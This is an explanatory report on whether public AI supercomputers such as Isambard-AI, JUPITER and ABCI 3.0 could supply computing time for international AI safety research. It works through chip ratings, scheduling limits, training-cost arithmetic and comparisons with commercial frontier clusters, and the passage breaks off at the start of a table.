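# Public AI supercomputers as shared capacity for international AI safety research

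## What is a public AI supercomputer, and why might safety researchers share one?

A public AI supercomputer is a large, mostly government-funded computer with chips suited to AI. Its operators allocate time on it by published rules. Examples include Isambard-AI in Bristol, JUPITER in Germany and ABCI in Japan. Researchers apply for an allocation, an amount of computing time over a fixed period, and then work on the machine remotely. Users of Isambard-AI model heart proteins, map air pollution across the UK and train language models that cover Welsh and Gaelic, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*.

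AI safety research needs the same kind of equipment. This research includes testing what models can do and tend to do, studying their internal workings, deliberately training models to see how faults arise, and testing remedies. An international effort to do such work might have staff and money but no data centre. The idea examined here is that governments would give it time on machines they already own, so it would not build its own. Judging this idea requires some arithmetic and a few technical terms.

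### From one chip to a cluster

The basic component of an AI supercomputer is the GPU (graphics processing unit), a chip originally designed to draw images. It has thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time. Training a language model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which is easy to divide among these units. The usual standard for comparison is Nvidia's H100. Isambard-AI uses it in the GH200 "superchip", which pairs one H100 with an ordinary processor, or CPU.

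A node is one server, a box that holds several GPUs along with CPUs, memory and network cards. Isambard-AI's nodes hold four superchips each. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a large language model, on servers with eight GPUs and two CPUs each, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). A cluster is a set of nodes networked so that many of them can work on one problem.

That network, the interconnect, matters a great deal in AI work. During training, groups of GPUs commonly process different portions of the text, and each group works out how the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its output) should change. The groups must combine their results before the next round can start, so a slow link delays every round. For *Deep Ignorance*, a safety study by the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025)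 trained models in about 131,000 such rounds over roughly five days, or one round every three or four seconds.

Links between chips also get slower with distance. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) describes a design in which the CPU and GPU inside one superchip exchange about 900 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's NVLink joins the four superchips of a node. Beyond the node, each superchip has a network card that carries 200 gigabits a second, or 25 gigabytes, about one thirty-sixth of the speed inside the superchip. A count of chips alone can therefore mislead. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a survey of about 500 machines, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) warn that inadequate networking can leave chips underused and prolong training, although an owner can usually upgrade the network.

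### Queues, clouds and company clusters

Users of a national supercomputer submit jobs to a shared batch queue instead of starting their own servers. Isambard-AI, run by the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS), is typical, and the centre's guide for newcomers, *How Isambard works*, explains the procedure. A user logs in to a shared entry computer, writes a script that names the program to run and the number of GPUs it needs, and submits the script to a scheduling program called Slurm. The job waits in the queue until enough GPUs are free, then runs unattended and releases them when it finishes.

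No ordinary job may run longer than 24 hours because, according to BriCS's *Job scheduling*, long jobs make everyone wait longer and interfere with maintenance and security patches. A training run that needs a week must therefore save its state at intervals (checkpointing) and resume from the saved copy in a new job. BriCS keeps a small reserve of nodes for debugging, where waiting in a queue would be frustrating. A user can have up to 16 GPUs there for up to eight hours, at one and a half times the normal charge.

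On a rented cloud, the customer chooses a type of server, keeps it running between tasks and pays for the time it runs. Isambard-AI, by contrast, has one type of GPU node, and each project receives its budget in advance, in node-hours. One node-hour is one server for one hour, so using a single GPU for an hour takes a quarter of a node-hour. Any node-hours left at the project's end date are lost. Isambard-AI's CPUs use the Arm design, so programs compiled for the more common x86 processors must be rebuilt before they will run.

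McIntosh-Smith and colleagues at Bristol knew that many AI researchers would be used to the cloud, so they planned for browser-based notebooks and frequent software updates, although the notebooks still go through the queue. They argue that some public clouds make it hard to find a large block of tightly networked GPUs in a single data centre, whereas their machine can run jobs on one GPU or thousands.

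A frontier training cluster is the set of chips, at one or more sites, that a company uses to train its most capable models. It has the same parts as a public supercomputer, but one developer decides what runs on it. Meta, for example, used up to 16,000 H100s to train Llama 3 405B and had no outside applicants to accommodate. The developer doesn't have to own the chips. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their capacity from cloud companies. Companies also hold most of the hardware. In the data that Pilz and colleagues collected, the public sector's share of AI supercomputing had fallen below 20% by 2025.

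### Counting the arithmetic

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. The total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second measures a computer's speed. A teraflop per second is a trillion operations a second. A petaflop is a thousand teraflops and an exaflop is a million teraflops. Writers usually drop the "per second" from these units.

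A chip's speed means little without its precision, the number of bits it uses for each number. Pilz and colleagues compare high precision to writing a sum of money down to the cent, and low precision to rounding it to "$15 billion", which takes less memory and less work. Much scientific simulation needs 64 bits. AI training mostly moved from 32 bits to 16 in the late 2010s, and some has since moved to 8. An H100 reaches about 67 teraflops at 64 bits, 989 at 16 and 1,979 at 8.

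Nvidia also lists figures twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros that fall in a set pattern. Ordinary training doesn't skip zeros this way, so the "dense" figure is the right one for estimates. The University of Bristol credits Isambard-AI with over 21 exaflops of AI performance and around 200 petaflops of traditional performance. The larger figure is for 8-bit calculations and matches the chips' sparse rating. For dense 16-bit calculations, the same 5,448 GPUs would peak at about 5.4 exaflops.

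Real programs run well below peak speed because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a training run achieves. *Estimation*, a guide to the methods of the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a typical range of 30 to 50% for large training runs.

A GPU-hour is one GPU for one hour. BriCS deducts the GPU-hours that the scheduler assigns to a job from the budget, even if the chips sit idle. H100-equivalents express the combined speed of different chips as a number of H100s. Epoch AI divides each chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by that of the H100, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast, equal about 2.3 million H100s. For chips without 8-bit arithmetic, it uses 16-bit speeds instead. The measure doesn't account for the interconnect between chips, so two systems with equal totals may train models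 at different speeds.

Two formulas connect the size of a model to the time it needs on a machine:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

Tokens are the words and fragments of words that software cuts the text into. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working backwards through the model to find the corrections takes about four more operations. Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their parameters for each token, so only the active part counts. The formula leaves out some of the work of relating tokens to one another, but this is often a small share of the total, for example about 2% for the model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour.

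For an H100-class chip at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, the denominator of the second formula is 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3,600, or about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per hour.

A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens of text is small by commercial standards but big enough for many experiments. Training it takes 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^11) = 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP. Dividing that by the hourly figure gives about 14,750 GPU-hours, or about 20 months on one GPU and just under five days on 128. On Isambard-AI, 128 GPUs are 32 nodes, so the training would use about 3,700 node-hours and need at least five consecutive jobs under the 24-hour limit.

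The formulas can be checked against a nearly identical case in the study by O'Brien and colleagues, which used 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens and 128 H100s. The formulas predict about 16,000 GPU-hours, and the team reports about 15,600. The team also reports 56% utilisation, but the first formula and their GPU-hours together imply about 41%. Their figure counts all the operations the chips performed, probably including intermediate steps that were redone to save memory, which the formula excludes. Using 56% in the second formula would therefore underestimate the GPU-hours by more than a quarter.

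Utilisation of 40% is a fair assumption for a team that knows its tools. Meta's engineers reached 38 to 43% on Llama 3 405B. *Neurograf v1* (2026), which describes a family of Romanian language models trained on four H100s, reports about 42% for the 6-billion-parameter version but only 12% for the smallest, where fixed overheads outweighed the useful work. Other recent results are much lower. Across the four test cases in *InfraRSI* (2026), the mean was 17% before tuning and 30% after. The Beam developers reached 21% on newer B300 chips, or 18% when the slow periods after restarts are included.

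The 7-billion-parameter model needs about 19,700 GPU-hours at 30% utilisation and about 34,000 at 17%. A visiting team new to the machine could easily use twice the hours it estimated, so it should ask for extra hours or for help from the centre's engineers when it applies for time.

### What safety researchers would run

The four kinds of safety research put different loads on a computer. Testing a model means running it many times on tasks that might reveal a dangerous skill or an unwanted tendency. This requires no training, but a large model may need several GPUs just to hold its parameters. Studying a model's internals means recording the numbers inside it as it runs and looking for the ones that cause a given behaviour. This requires access to the parameters, which a company's chat service does not provide. Outside researchers therefore mostly rely on open-weight models, whose parameters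 anyone can download.

Training models to study faults takes many GPU-hours because the experimenter needs at least two models that differ in one respect. O'Brien and colleagues tested a remedy this way, which they could not have done by querying a finished commercial product. They trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with material related to biological threats removed, then tried to teach the missing knowledge back. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this retraining, more than ten times as many as models with existing safeguards added after training, and their general abilities did not suffer. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when a prompt supplied it.

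The pretraining for that project ran under a computing contract worth $476,000. University groups often can't afford that, though a well-funded institute can. A safety team's demand for computing is also uneven. It may need 128 GPUs for a week and then only a few for two months while it examines the results, so its own chips would sit idle for much of the year. Cost and uneven demand are the practical reasons to share a machine. A large one with many users can handle these bursts, provided the queue is short when the safety team needs it and the owners don't put their own jobs first.

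The UK has already linked public computing to safety work at the national level. In spring 2023 a review called *The Future of Compute* recommended an AI Research Resource, a set of AI computers for the country's researchers, and that year's spring budget put £100 million towards it. The government chose Bristol as a site in September. On 1 November, as the AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park, it tripled the sum to £300 million and added a second machine, Dawn, in Cambridge. The UK government's *Technology Secretary announces investment boost* listed safety testing of advanced models among the machines' uses, alongside drug discovery and clean energy. The Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team working on the risks of the most advanced systems, was to have priority access. A day later the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised priority access to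 the institute too, which has since become the AI Security Institute.

The institute was among the intended users when a first phase of 168 superchips went live in 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *Bristol goes live with UK AI supercomputer*. The full machine began taking users in August 2025. In this case, one government gave its own institute priority on its own hardware. An international effort would need several governments to give similar priority to a body that none of them controls alone.

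## Which public machines exist, and how large are they?

About a dozen publicly owned computers are big enough to matter to an international pool. For AI work, the most useful measure of their size is dense 16-bit speed. Their theoretical peaks range from under 1 exaflop for Dawn in Cambridge to about 50 for Aurora in Illinois, and most are between 4 and 25.

Owners seldom publish the number of GPUs in a comparable form. The best public record is the TOP500, which ranks supercomputers by 64-bit speed every June and November. Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), who compile it, list each machine's "cores" rather than its GPUs. This figure adds the CPU cores to the larger processing blocks inside the GPUs, so anyone can calculate the number of chips from it. A GH200 superchip has 72 CPU cores and 132 GPU blocks, or 204 in all. JUPITER's entry lists 4,801,344 cores, and dividing by 204 gives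 exactly 23,536 superchips.

A machine's peak speed is its number of chips multiplied by the maker's rating for each chip. The H100, the H200 and the GPU in the GH200 are all rated at 989 teraflops for dense 16-bit work, because they share one processor design and differ mainly in memory. The older A100 is rated at 312 teraflops. AMD's MI250X is rated at 383, its MI300A at about 980 and its recent MI355X at about 2,500. Intel's Data Center GPU Max is rated at roughly 830.

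### The machines side by side

| Machine | Country and owner or host | Chips | Dense 16-bit peak (exaflops) | Installed | Power (MW) | Main purpose | TOP500 rank, November 2026 (64-bit petaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | US, Argonne National Laboratory | 63,744 Intel Max | 53 | 2023 | 38.7 | Open science | 4 (1,012) |
| El Capitan | US, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | 45,000 MI300A | 44 | 2024 | 29.7 | Nuclear weapons research | 2 (1,809) |
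| JUPITER | Germany, EuroHPC and Jülich | 23,536 GH200 | 23 | 2025 | 15.8 | Simulation and AI | 5 (1,000) |
| Frontier | US, Oak Ridge National Laboratory | 38,416 MI250X | 15 | 2021 | 24.6 | Open science | 3 (1,353) |
| Alps | Switzerland, national supercomputing centre | at least 10,400 GH200 | 10 | 2024 | 7.1 | Science, weather and AI | 10 (435) |
| Lux | US, Oak Ridge and AMD | over 4,000 MI355X | over 10 | 2026 | – | AI for science; AMD's own use | 14 (221) |
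| Hangang | South Korea, national science computing institute | about 8,000 GH200 | 8 | 2026 | – | Science and AI | 12 (343) |
| ABCI 3.0 | Japan, AIST | 6,128 H200 | 6.1 | 2024 | 3.6 for about half the machine | AI research and development | about 21 (145) |
| Isambard-AI | UK, University of Bristol | 5,448 GH200 | 5.4 | 2025 | about 5 | AI research | about 15 (217) |
| LUMI | Finland, EuroHPC and CSC | at least 11,664 MI250X | 4.5 | 2023 | 7.1 | General science | 11 (380) |
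| MareNostrum 5 (GPU part) | Spain, EuroHPC and Barcelona | 4,480 H100 | 4.4 | 2023 | 4.2 | General science | about 18 (175) |
| Leonardo | Italy, EuroHPC and CINECA | 13,824 A100 | 4.3 to 5 | 2023 | 7.5 | General science | 13 (241) |
| Dawn | UK, University of Cambridge | 1,024 Intel Max | 0.9 | 2023 | – | AI and simulation | below 20 |
| LineShine | China, Shenzhen supercomputing centre | 45,360 LX2 CPUs | – | 2025 | 42.2 | Research | 1 (2,198) |

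The chip counts marked "at least" cover only the nodes that took part in the TOP500 test. The ranks marked "about" are inferred. TOP500 (2026) reports that the top ten systems did not change between June and November 2026. Hangang entered at 12th and Lux at 14th, which leaves 13th for Leonardo and pushes the machines below it down two places. Another newcomer or an upgrade could have moved those machines further.

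The machines in Europe, the UK, Switzerland and Japan are the natural starting point for a shared pool. Together, JUPITER, Alps, ABCI 3.0, Isambard-AI, LUMI, MareNostrum 5 and Leonardo provide about 58 exaflops at 16-bit precision, equivalent to about 59,000 H100s. JUPITER, in Germany, accounts for two-fifths of that, so the pool would be much smaller without Germany, however many other countries joined.

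### Isambard-AI, JUPITER and ABCI 3.0

Isambard-AI's 1,362 nodes stand in 13 cabinets. Twelve large cabinets hold 1,320 nodes in total and a smaller one holds 42, according to *Isambard AI*, a page on Glenn Lockwood's website. Those 42 nodes have 168 superchips, the same number as the first phase that opened in 2024. ITPro's *Inside Isambard-AI* reports that the machine has 25 petabytes of storage. The consumer technology site TweakTown gives a power figure of 5 megawatts in *NVIDIA unveils UKs fastest and one of the worlds most efficient supercomputers*. That figure is best read as approximate, but it is plausible, because JUPITER's power per chip would put Isambard-AI near 4 megawatts.

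The University of Bristol advertises the machine as the world's 11th fastest, which was true in November 2025. It had fallen to 13th by June 2026 and is probably 15th now, because newer systems have overtaken it. Its measured speed is still 216.5 petaflops.

JUPITER is at the Jülich research centre in western Germany. The centre owns it jointly with EuroHPC, the European body that buys supercomputers with EU and national money. JUPITER uses the same superchip as Isambard-AI and has more than four times as many. Each superchip also has a network link of the same speed, though JUPITER uses Nvidia's InfiniBand network and Isambard-AI uses HPE's Slingshot. A team whose software runs on one machine should find the other fairly familiar.

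JUPITER reached full size in stages, measuring 793.4 petaflops in June 2025 and exactly one exaflop that November, according to a DatacenterDynamics report reposted in *Top500 Supercomputers List, November 2025* (2025). The November result made it Europe's first exascale machine, meaning one that reaches an exaflop at 64 bits. It is also the most energy-efficient of the five exascale machines on the list, performing about 63 billion operations a second per watt, compared with 26 billion for Aurora.

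Japan's ABCI 3.0, owned by the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), is in Kashiwa, near Tokyo. It has 766 servers with eight H200s each. The H200 calculates no faster than an H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for the standard H100. One ABCI server can therefore hold a model of around 500 billion parameters at 16 bits. This is useful for research on large open-weight models because the team doesn't have to spread the model over several servers.

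The TOP500 understates the size of ABCI 3.0. Its entry lists 479,232 cores. A server with two 48-core CPUs and eight GPUs counts as 1,152 cores, so the test ran on 416 servers, or 54% of the machine. If the other servers had performed equally well, the result would have been about 267 petaflops instead of 145, and the machine would rank 13th. The listed power of 3.6 megawatts covers the same 416 servers, and the whole machine would draw closer to 6.6 megawatts.

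The 7-billion-parameter model in the earlier example needs about 14,750 GPU-hours. If the work divided perfectly, it would occupy the whole of Isambard-AI for 2.7 hours, ABCI 3.0 for 2.4 hours or JUPITER for 38 minutes. No real run divides perfectly over so many chips, and no centre would clear its queue for one, but a few such models would use only a small part of any of these machines' yearly capacity.

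### The rest of Europe

Alps, at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in Lugano, is the second-largest machine in Europe for AI. It has about twice as many GH200 chips as Isambard-AI. The centre inaugurated it in September 2024 after an upgrade (Balci, 2026, *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026*).

LUMI in Finland has AMD chips instead of Nvidia's. LUMI (2026) reports that the machine has supported more than 4,600 projects in 40 scientific fields, which suggests that a general-purpose national machine spreads its time thinly. Leonardo in Bologna has more GPUs than Isambard-AI and ABCI 3.0 put together, but they are A100s, a generation older. Leonardo's A100s have 124 processing blocks instead of the usual 108, so the machine's true peak is probably near the top of the range in the table. MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona has H100s with 64 gigabytes of memory, a little less than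 the standard model. It also has a large CPU-only section, which is of little use for training language models.

Europe's second exascale machine, Alice Recoque, is due in France in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). AMD and the French company Eviden are building it.

Dawn, in Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel GPUs and about a sixth of the 16-bit speed of Isambard-AI, its partner in Bristol. In January 2026 the UK government announced £36 million for a successor, now called Zenith, with AMD's MI355X chips, and promised six times Dawn's computing power. If that multiple refers to 16-bit speed, Zenith would reach about 5 exaflops, roughly the same as Isambard-AI.

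### The United States, China and other countries

The US Department of Energy owns three of the five exascale machines. El Capitan serves the nuclear weapons programme, so it can be left out of a civilian safety pool. Frontier and Aurora are used for open science. Aurora ranks first in the table, but its listed 16-bit peak of 53 exaflops may be too high. Intel rates each GPU at 52 teraflops for 64-bit work, while Aurora's official peak in the TOP500 works out to only 31 per GPU, presumably because the chips run at a lower clock speed to save power. The same proportional reduction would lower its 16-bit peak to about 32 exaflops, which is still higher than JUPITER's.

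Lux, the newest US machine, opened to scientific users at Oak Ridge on 16 November 2026. *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026) reports that it has over 4,000 MI355X chips in more than 500 nodes and is the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal between AMD and the Department of Energy. The second, Discovery, is due in 2028.

The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026) reports that Lux will supply 3.5 million node-hours a year. About half goes to the Genesis Mission, the department's programme to use AI in science, and AMD gets the rest. With eight GPUs to a node, the government's half is about 14 million GPU-hours a year, the equivalent of 1,600 GPUs running continuously. Together, those GPUs have a 16-bit peak of about 4 exaflops. The public part of Lux is therefore smaller than Isambard-AI, although the whole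 machine is almost twice as large.

An arrangement like this one reduces what the public pays for a new machine. It also makes the machine's size a poor guide to how much computing capacity its government could pledge to others.

China's LineShine, in Shenzhen, took first place on the TOP500 list in June 2026, the first Chinese machine to lead it since 2017. It has no GPUs. Cozma (2026), in *TOP500 at ISC'26*, describes its LX2 processor as a 304-core CPU that delivers 60.3 teraflops at 64 bits and draws 690 watts. The machine's core count implies 45,360 of these processors. Together they would draw about 31 of its 42 megawatts, with the rest going to memory, networking and other components. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the machine would train a language model, and its makers have given TOP500 only one result at lower precision.

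South Korea has recently gained the most capacity. Hangang was the largest newcomer in November 2026. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) gives its speed as 342.6 petaflops, from GH200 superchips. JUPITER and Isambard-AI achieve 42 or 43 teraflops per superchip in the same test, which implies that Hangang has about 8,000 superchips. Korea also has a cluster of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, which ranked 20th in June. The company NHN Cloud hosts the cluster, which is listed under the initials of Korea's National IT Industry Promotion Agency.

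Official figures for India and Canada are harder to compare with these. The Indian government counts more than 38,000 GPUs under its IndiaAI Mission, but they are not a public machine, because private companies own them and the state subsidises the rent. Canada's fastest listed computer in November 2025 belonged to the telephone company Telus and ran at 22.74 petaflops, according to IT Brief UK. Any publicly owned Canadian machine on that list was therefore less than a ninth as fast as Isambard-AI in 64-bit calculations.

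### The hardware behind Europe's AI factories

The EU's 19 "AI factories" are centres that give companies and researchers computing time, data and technical help. EuroHPC chose them in three rounds between December 2024 and October 2025. Some already have a computer, but EuroHPC chose most of them based on plans to buy one.

Two of the factories rely mainly on existing machines. The German factory at Jülich uses JUPITER, and the Greek factory uses DAEDALUS, which entered the TOP500 at 31st in June 2026 (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

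Italy and Spain chose to upgrade existing machines. The Italian factory has added LISA, which extends Leonardo and first appeared in the TOP500 in November 2026, and plans a new machine after it. The Barcelona factory uses MareNostrum 5 and an upgrade to it.

The other 15 depend on new hardware:

- France is waiting for Alice Recoque.
- Finland plans a successor to LUMI for AI work, and can use LUMI until then.
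- Sweden already has Arrhenius, which entered the list at 42nd in June, but its factory's plan is for a separate AI machine.
- Stuttgart, Luxembourg, Austria, Bulgaria, Slovenia, Czechia, Lithuania, the Netherlands and Romania each plan a machine, as do Poznań and Kraków in Poland and a second Spanish site in Galicia.

EuroHPC said in November 2026 that all its operational supercomputers were on the TOP500 and named LISA as the newcomer, so hardly any of the planned machines can have been running by then. Counting the 19 AI factories as 19 sources of computing time for a pool would greatly overestimate what exists today, though the total should grow considerably as the new machines arrive.

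### Why headline speeds mislead

Isambard-AI's headline performance figure is 21 AI exaflops. Nvidia announced ABCI 3.0 at 6 AI exaflops, even though it has 12% more chips of the same speed. Both figures are correct, but they are based on different measures of performance.

The Isambard-AI and ABCI figures differ mainly because they assume different kinds of arithmetic. Nvidia's highest rating for the GPU in a GH200 is 3,958 teraflops, which assumes 8-bit numbers and sparsity (the skipping of zeros). Multiplying that by 5,448 chips gives Isambard-AI's headline figure of 21.6 exaflops. Without sparsity, the total halves to 10.8, and using 16-bit numbers halves it again to 5.4. ABCI's 6 exaflops is a 16-bit figure without sparsity, since 6,128 chips at 989 teraflops each come to 6.1.

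At 40% utilisation, Isambard-AI would deliver about 2.2 exaflops of useful 16-bit arithmetic, a tenth of its headline figure. A team that trains partly in 8 bits could get more.

JUPITER is more confusing because two 8-bit figures are in circulation, 40 exaflops and "more than 70". Its 23,536 superchips would reach 46.6 exaflops at Nvidia's dense 8-bit rating and 93 with sparsity, neither of which matches. The difference is probably due to clock speed. JUPITER's official 64-bit peak of 1,226 petaflops is 52 teraflops per superchip, or 78% of the 67 that Nvidia advertises for the GPU. Applying the same 78% to the 8-bit ratings gives about 36 exaflops dense and 72 sparse.

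So "more than 70" looks like the sparse figure at JUPITER's actual clock speed. The figure of 40 is most likely a rounded dense number, since it falls between the two dense estimates of 36 and 46.6. If so, the two figures describe the same chips with and without zero-skipping. For 16-bit training, the comparable peak is 23 exaflops at Nvidia's rating, or about 18 if the lower clock speed applies.

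You can usually tell what kind of arithmetic a headline performance figure assumes by dividing it by the number of chips and comparing the result with the chip maker's ratings. For the H100 family, a result near 1,000 teraflops means dense 16-bit, near 2,000 means dense 8-bit or sparse 16-bit, and near 4,000 means sparse 8-bit. If the owner won't say how many chips the machine has, the headline figure is nearly useless for planning.

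### What the TOP500 measures

The TOP500 avoids these problems by timing every machine on the same task. This gives a measured speed that others can check, unlike headline AI figures. The task, High Performance Linpack, is to solve a very large set of simultaneous equations with 64-bit numbers. Isambard-AI's run had about 10.4 million unknowns. Solving a system with N unknowns takes roughly two-thirds of N³ operations, or about 7.5 × 10^20 here. At 216.5 petaflops, that takes 58 minutes.

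The TOP500 test measures 64-bit speed, which is the wrong speed for AI. Chip designers have recently put most of their effort into 16-bit and lower-precision arithmetic, and 64-bit speed has grown slowly or fallen. Frontier's chips have a peak dense 16-bit speed of about 11 exaflops for every exaflop the machine scores on the TOP500 test. The ratio is 23 for JUPITER and at least 45 for Lux.

As a result, the ranking often puts machines in the wrong order for AI work. Frontier ranks above JUPITER but has about two-thirds of its 16-bit speed. LUMI is four places above Isambard-AI but is somewhat slower at 16 bits. Lux and Isambard-AI are adjacent, with almost identical scores, but Lux has nearly twice the 16-bit peak speed.

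Korea's B200 cluster is a more extreme case. Nvidia rates the B200 at no more than about 40 teraflops for 64-bit work, well below the H100, and at about 2,250 for dense 16-bit work. To score 137.4 petaflops, the cluster must have at least 3,400 B200s, with a 16-bit peak of 7.7 exaflops or more. That peak is over 40% higher than Isambard-AI's, but the cluster ranked seven places lower on the same June list.

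TOP500 also publishes results from a mixed-precision version of the test, in which a machine does most of the arithmetic with shorter numbers and then corrects the answer to 64-bit accuracy. TOP500 (2026) reports that LineShine reached 7.92 exaflops on this version, 3.6 times its ordinary score. That is a modest gain for a machine of its size. By comparison, the Nvidia H100's dense 16-bit ratings are about 15 times its 64-bit ones, although machines never achieve that full ratio on a mixed-precision test. The available evidence suggests that LineShine, though the world's fastest supercomputer, is not the best public machine for AI.

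All these computers perform worse, to some degree, on HPCG, a test that resembles many scientific simulations. In this test, the processors spend most of their time fetching data from memory. LineShine leads the HPCG ranking too, with 22 petaflops, which is 1% of its main score.

The list is also incomplete. Submission is voluntary, and The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* notes that many large machines are never submitted. Some entries, like ABCI 3.0's, cover only part of a machine. Not every machine on the list is public. Two of the top ten belong to the Italian energy company Eni, and one belongs to Microsoft.

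Only 27 systems were new to the Top500 list in November 2026, the fewest in its history. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that the organisers attribute this to AI companies buying up chips and memory for their own data centres, not to a slowdown in technology. Public centres must buy in the same market, so some of the planned European machines could arrive late or be smaller than intended.

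## How do they compare with the clusters that train frontier models?

JUPITER, the largest public machine in Europe, has about 1.6% of the computing capacity of the largest commercial AI site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Isambard-AI has about 0.4%. Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI, the company behind the Grok models, and Epoch AI estimates the site's capacity at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. JUPITER, Isambard-AI and ABCI 3.0 together have 2.4% of that. The seven machines in Europe, the UK, Switzerland and Japan that would be the natural starting pool have about 4% in total.

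| Site or machine | Owner (main user) | H100-equivalents | Power (MW) | Share of Colossus 2's computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI (several) | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | 100% |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle (OpenAI) | 1,019,000 | 824 | 69% |
| New Carlisle | Amazon (Anthropic) | 818,000 | 1,037 | 55% |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 | 52% |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft (OpenAI, Microsoft) | 769,000 | 636 | 52% |
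| Seven public machines together | – | about 59,000 | about 53 | 4% |
| JUPITER | EuroHPC and Jülich | 23,536 | 15.8 | 1.6% |
| ABCI 3.0 | AIST | 6,128 | about 6.6 | 0.4% |
| Isambard-AI | University of Bristol | 5,448 | about 5 | 0.4% |

Comparing the clusters by power gives much the same proportions, although the public and commercial figures measure slightly different things. Most public figures are the power a machine drew during the TOP500 test, while commercial figures are the power a site's computing equipment could draw. Epoch AI notes that average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of that capacity. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50% to the capacity figure.

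Epoch AI warns in its data notes that the H100-equivalent isn't well defined and gives a "sense" of size more than a precise measurement. But even a 30% error would hardly matter for this comparison.

### Which site is the largest?

Epoch AI's pages seem to differ on which data center is largest. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, puts New Carlisle first at 1,037 MW and Colossus 2 second at 946 MW, while the table above puts Colossus 2 first at 1,246 MW.

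The main reason is timing. A report published on 6 November and listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, which it calls the world's largest AI data centre. Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents, so Colossus 2 must have had about 1.1 million that day. The figure of 1,475,000 is therefore newer (Epoch last updated the dataset on 23 November), and this section uses it throughout.

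The ranking also depends on the measure. On 6 November, New Carlisle had more electrical capacity than Colossus 2 but about a quarter less computing power, because some sites have more energy-efficient chips than others. Colossus 2 had the most computing power on both dates.

These figures also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the dataset, put Stargate Abilene in Texas at 764,000 H100-equivalents on 28 October. By that figure, JUPITER has 3% of Abilene's capacity, Isambard-AI has 0.7%, and those two plus ABCI 3.0 have about 5%. Four days later, the log raised Abilene to 1,019,000, an increase of more than four times the combined capacity of the seven public machines. However, Epoch generates the log automatically, and its June projections had Abilene reaching about a million on exactly 1 November, so the increase may come from that forecast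 rather than a new observation.

Epoch AI estimates most of these numbers from satellite images of cooling equipment, permits, and company filings. It uses this evidence to estimate how much electrical power a site can use, then converts that into computing capacity using the efficiency of the owner's usual chips. For record-holding sites, Epoch AI expects its computing estimate to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value about 80% of the time. The estimates for Colossus 2 are more certain than most because its owner has disclosed chip counts.

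### A site is not a training run

The table's figure of 1.5 million H100s is a total for the whole Memphis site, not necessarily the number SpaceXAI uses at once to train its models. Epoch counts buildings as one data centre if they stand close together, usually within 10 km, and share an owner or operator. The buildings may not be networked together. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists three users of the site: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor.

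Much of the capacity also goes to serving users. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used roughly half of its computing in 2025 to serve users and the other half for research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development computing went to experiments rather than final training runs.

Two other facts have the opposite effect. A single training run can use several sites, though Epoch AI describes this as uncommon and so far demonstrated only below frontier scale. Developers also have more than one site each. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents in total and Anthropic about 1.19 million. Even SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers in Epoch's estimates, had 615,000, ten times as many as the seven public machines combined.

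So the site figures are best treated as an upper limit on the computing power one location could devote to one model. Estimates of individual training runs allow a more direct comparison.

### What a whole public machine could train

Suppose JUPITER stopped all other work for 90 days and trained a single model at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation. It would perform:

23,536 chips × 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP

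The same calculation gives 1.7 × 10^25 for Isambard-AI and 1.9 × 10^25 for ABCI 3.0. The next table shows how long some well-known models would take to train. The training estimates and confidence labels are from Epoch AI, except for Grok 4, which Epoch AI describes as the largest known training run. The Colossus 2 column treats the whole site as one cluster, which is unrealistic but useful for comparison.

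| Model | Estimated training FLOP | Epoch's label | Isambard-AI | JUPITER | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
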